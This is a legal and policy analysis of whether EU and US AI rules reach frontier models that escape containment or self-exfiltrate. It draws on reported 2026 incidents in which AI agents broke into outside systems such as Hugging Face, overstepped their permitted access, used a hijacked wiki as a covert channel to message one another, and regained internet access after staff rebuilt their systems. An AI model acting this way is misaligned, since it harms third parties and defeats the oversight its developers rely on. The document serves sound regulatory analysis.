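A government that can't control the developer might be able to control the websites that distribute its models. CEPS proposes legal duties for platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which it calls the chokepoint for model files. For instance, a platform could refuse to host a very large model until its developer had notified the Commission, or remove one when officials found a serious danger.

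This would be easier than pursuing every user. There are few big platforms, they have European customers, and most people look for models on them. The Commission's guidelines allow reasonable security measures, such as identity checks, without loss of the open-source exemption. These measures must not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. Checking who downloads M from a platform would discourage casual misuse and give investigators somewhere to start.

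But CEPS points out that model files spread through mirrors and torrents, which let users copy a file directly from one another. If 5,000 people downloaded M on its first day, removing it on the second would leave 5,000 possible sources. A platform would also struggle to recognise a renamed copy with slightly altered weights. If it faced large fines for mistakes, it might remove harmless models, which would hurt the New Zealand broadcaster more than a criminal gang.

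European law also limits such duties. Article 2(5) of the EU AI Act leaves unchanged the liability rules in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under those rules, a platform is generally not liable for illegal files it doesn't know about, and governments can't make it monitor everything its users upload. A duty to check large models at upload would have to be narrow enough to comply with those rules.

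Companies that run open models for paying customers may be a better place to intervene, because few people can afford eight H100 chips of their own. These companies have accounts and logs, and could cut off a customer who used M to attack hospitals, much as Lab A could before it published the weights. But a careful criminal would rent chips and install M himself. Regulators would then have to ask the chip-rental company to identify him, and it may not know which model its customers are running.

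## Does any trigger work when a model gets out on its own?

Most AI law starts from someone's decision to supply a model or to use one. When Lab A publishes M, someone at the company decides to upload the weights and someone elsewhere decides to run them, so a regulator can at least look for both people. If M gets out without permission, nobody has decided to supply it, and perhaps nobody has decided to use it.

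The problem is worse for self-exfiltration than for a containment failure. If M broke into a hospital's network in Tampere while running on Lab A's own computers, Lab A could at least switch it off.

### Who uses an escaped model?

The "output" requirement is the easy part of the EU's output trigger to meet. The Commission has already treated an agent's actions as output, and commands that lock a hospital's files are actions.

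The word "used" fits badly because the hospital is the victim of M's commands, not their user. Lab A might have used them if M was doing a test for the company, but Lab A didn't want the attack and may not have known about it. The clause doesn't specify who must use the output, so the Commission could argue that it is enough that the commands ran on a computer in Finland. But Recital 22 refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", and no person intended this.

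Lab A could also cite the Commission's exception to the transparency duties for unforeseeable use. But escapes have become harder to call unforeseeable since the summer of 2026, when several labs found that their models had got out during tests.

During a containment failure, the deployer is arguably still Lab A, which started the test and owns the computers, just as a haulage firm is still using its lorry when the brakes fail. Self-exfiltration is different because Lab A has no practical authority over the copy. The company that owns the foreign server rents out machines and may not know what is running on them. If M paid with a stolen account, the account holder is another victim.

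| What M does | Output? | Used in the EU? | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the hospital during a test at Lab A | Yes | Doubtful | Probably Lab A |
| Attacks it from a copy on an unknown server | Yes | Doubtful | Perhaps nobody |
| Attacks it after a criminal finds the copy and directs it | Yes | Arguably | The criminal |

Even if the Commission won all these arguments, Lab A would have only the light duties from the Munich example, and none of them concerns keeping M contained.

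### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's internal research model carried out most of the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had already released the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own models on 20 July and announced the connection the next day.

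Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and it blames this mainly on a test environment that had internet access by mistake.

Another case came to light in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers found OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. Of these cases, this one comes closest to the wording of the output trigger, because the posts were plainly output and were on a German site. But the only readers known to have used them were other AI agents.

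As far as is publicly known, no model has yet copied its own weights out of its developer's control in a real incident. Anthropic states that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of the company's three cases, and OpenAI describes stolen credentials and data but no copying of weights. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no model could do this. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters, and OpenAI has since tightened its control over access to model weights.

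### The EU's response

JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that both companies told EU officials about their incidents. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that Brussels had learned of the OpenAI breach "from a corporate blog". The AI Office may have heard separately, since notifying the Office does not also notify Parliament.

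After its general requests for information in August, the Commission had to explain why the Act covered models being tested. It told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use such as this testing might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty.

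*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The Commission's other legal theory, which an official gave Euronews, is that the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market. The official's example, which Bot Mutiny relays, was Hugging Face, because the breach affected some of its EU customers. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

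The comparison with a laboratory leak is a good one, but it supports a law that the EU doesn't have. Biosafety rules apply to a laboratory before anything leaks, because of what it stores, while the AI Act's rules on models apply to a company because of what it puts on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during testing as putting an agent into service. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, the think tank cep also points to the testing exemption in Article 2(8), since the affected model was unreleased.

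The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that probably won't help the Commission, because such testing has to be a planned exercise and nobody planned to involve Hugging Face. Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, told MLex that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. That is a persuasive argument about what the law should do, but a court has to find support for it in the Act's wording.

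According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

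Bloomberg's sources described another theory, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This looks stronger than the escape theory because it rests on a duty the companies already have for the models they sell in Europe. If OpenAI tested Sol in an environment it had not properly secured, the Commission could ask whether the company had adequately assessed Sol's risks, wherever the agents went afterwards.

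### Did OpenAI have to report?

Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act made the Hugging Face incident reportable but may not require reports of future ones. Under Article 55, OpenAI had to report the incident "without undue delay" if the Act covered a model involved in the breach and the breach was serious enough.

The Act probably covered at least one of the models involved, Sol. OpenAI had already released Sol, so the testing exemption no longer applied and the Article 55 duties continued during the test. OpenAI might reply that it tested an unreleased version with weaker refusals. That reply is not very convincing, because the duties last for a model's whole life and loosening a model's safeguards for a week doesn't usually create a new model.

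Without Sol, the Commission would have had to rely on one of its contested theories about internal models. One of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed was such a case. The only model involved was an internal research model, which broke into a company's application and stopped when it identified the target as real. If a released model has to be involved, Anthropic had no duty to report that incident, although the company was no less affected. Herbosch's worry about future incidents therefore already applied in July.

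It is less clear whether the Hugging Face breach counts as a serious incident under the Act. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Hacking is not listed as a category. Nobody was hurt, but Hugging Face lost some private data and had to repair its systems, which might count as a breach of fundamental rights or harm to property.

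OpenAI filed a formal report about the German wiki, though the Commission wouldn't say when. It didn't file one about another incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which noted that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. The AI Office knew about RubyGems anyway and was in contact with the company.

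The Hugging Face breach also happened before the Commission gained its power to fine, so OpenAI could argue that only its later conduct counts.

### What counts as an incident

The EU's Code of Practice is more specific than the Act. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes a model exfiltrating its own weights, and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its models to the breach, so under the Code it would have had until 25 July to report it.

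But the Code is voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the signatories, while Meta has not signed. Meta's Muse Spark also broke into outside systems during an evaluation, according to the legal commentary on Huxiu. Meta's only deadline is the Act's "without undue delay". A signatory could also argue that the Code can't count a cyber breach as a "serious incident" if the Act's definition excludes it.

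California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Three of the definition's four categories, including those for stolen weights and loss of control, require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

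| What happens | EU Code of Practice | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into another company, and nobody is hurt | Report within 5 days | Report only if the deception category applies |
| A model copies out its own weights, and nobody is hurt | Report within 5 days | Report only if the deception category applies |
| A developer loses control of a model, which injures someone seriously | Report within 15 days | Report within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
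| A developer loses control of a model, with no damage | No clear deadline | Report only if the deception category applies |

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in July. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face breach met every part of the deception category. The models got round their restrictions, but they may have just tried whatever worked, without hiding it. The requirement about the test's purpose was arguably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception. Arnold and Llerena thought the increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to show, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

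They wrote in July, and OpenAI's fuller account in August slightly changes the assessment. It describes agents that communicated through unauthorised channels and regained internet access after staff had rebuilt the system the agents had misused. That strengthens the case that they subverted controls, though bypassing controls isn't the same as lying about it. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that loss-of-control incidents are possible with today's models. Its lawyers would find it harder after those statements to deny that the breach had shown an increased risk.

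Arnold and Llerena see a circular problem in the state laws, because officials need a report to find out whether a model deceived its developer, but the developer has to report only if the model did. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. One objection is that minor cases could overwhelm officials, since METR has found that models routinely cheat on its hardest tests. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine most of these cases in periodic reports and save rapid notices for emergencies.

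### Deadlines start when somebody notices

A short deadline only helps if the developer notices the incident. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the incident. Anthropic found in late July that its earliest incidents dated from April, and the two victims it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, found the agents on the German wiki.

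Victims may not know which lab to contact. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events over five days but could not tell which model was attacking it, according to Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*. A regulator that received prompt reports from both victims and labs could match them. For example, if the hospital in Tampere reported an unexplained intrusion on Monday and Lab A reported a missing test agent on Tuesday, an official with both reports could tell the hospital to call Lab A.

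Speed matters even more for self-exfiltration. Sending one copy of M's weights over a one-gigabit connection takes 67 minutes, so a single server could send 21 copies in a day, 64 in the 72 hours that New York allows for reporting an incident and about 320 in California's fifteen days. Running them all would be much harder, but they could be stored and run later. California's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger would help only if Lab A recognised the danger without knowing where the model was.

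### Duties that survive the escape

An escape changes neither the amount of compute used to train M nor where Lab A is based. Duties that depend on these facts still apply to Lab A afterwards and, more importantly, applied before the escape.

A compute threshold helps here because it applies to whoever trained the model. OpenAI described the research model that drove the breach as comparable in scale to Sol, so a threshold that covered Sol would probably have covered it too. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from members of Congress Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, uses a similar threshold based on training cost. It would require developers of models that cost at least $100 million to train to keep the ability to slow them or shut them down. At $3 per chip-hour, M's training run would have cost about $185 million, so the bill would cover it. The switch would stop M during a containment failure,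 but not a copy on someone else's server.

A domicile trigger also applies early enough. California's duties on unreleased weights and internal use apply to Lab A before anything escapes, and rules like these can address the failure at OpenAI, which monitored most of its internal coding agents but not the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems. But California's law would not have required that monitoring, because the developer writes its own plan.

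The federal government can act on developers at home too. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, reports that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. The commission did not need a law on frontier AI to do this. OpenAI also delayed the release of Sol at the government's request, according to Lawfare. Pressure over releases does nothing about a research model that the developer never plans to release.

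From January, New York's law is unusual in also covering frontier models that are merely "operating" in the state. If a copy of M started running on a server in Buffalo, Lab A could come within scope even if it had kept all its own work in California. But a court might decide that a model operates in New York only when a company operates it there. The law would also apply to Lab A only after the copy had arrived, so the duties meant to prevent an escape would come too late.

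An escape alone can't activate the access trigger. M isn't a person or a company, so it can't supply itself "in the course of a commercial activity", and Lab A hasn't supplied it either. Lab A would probably have Article 55 duties after the escape only if it had already sold M in Europe.

This fits poorly with the Commission's advice. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous. OpenAI never meant to put its research model on the market, which is the main reason the AI Act might not have applied to it.

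### Computer-crime and liability law

Commentary on Huxiu points out that what OpenAI's models did would have been a series of crimes if a person had done it. Computer-crime laws have no training threshold and apply whether or not anyone sold the software. But they generally punish people who knowingly break in, and OpenAI says it neither instructed its agents to attack Hugging Face nor foresaw that they would, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). A prosecutor would have an easier case against a lab that repeated the same test, with the same weaknesses, after an escape.

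A legal non-profit is already testing this kind of law by suing OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the breach violated California's computer-crime statute. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit. Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI on repairs and has not publicly tried to hold it responsible. A small company that depends on the labs for customers or tools might make the same choice, and then no court would examine what went wrong.

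HSF Kramer notes that data-protection law applies whether or not the attacker is human. Under the GDPR, an organisation that loses control of personal data normally has 72 hours to tell its regulator. That deadline would apply to the hospital in Tampere if M reached its patient records, but the lab that built M might have no duty to tell anyone in Europe.

The hospital could also sue Lab A for negligence. EU rules normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, so a Finnish court could apply Finnish law regardless of where M was running or who was using it. This rule fits escapes much better than the output trigger does. If Lab A expected to pay for the damage, it would also have a reason to spend money on containment before an escape.

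But the hospital would have to show that M caused the damage and that Lab A had been careless, and most of the evidence would be in California. Under product liability law, the hospital would not have to prove carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it exempts a manufacturer from liability if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so Lab A could argue that M was never for sale.
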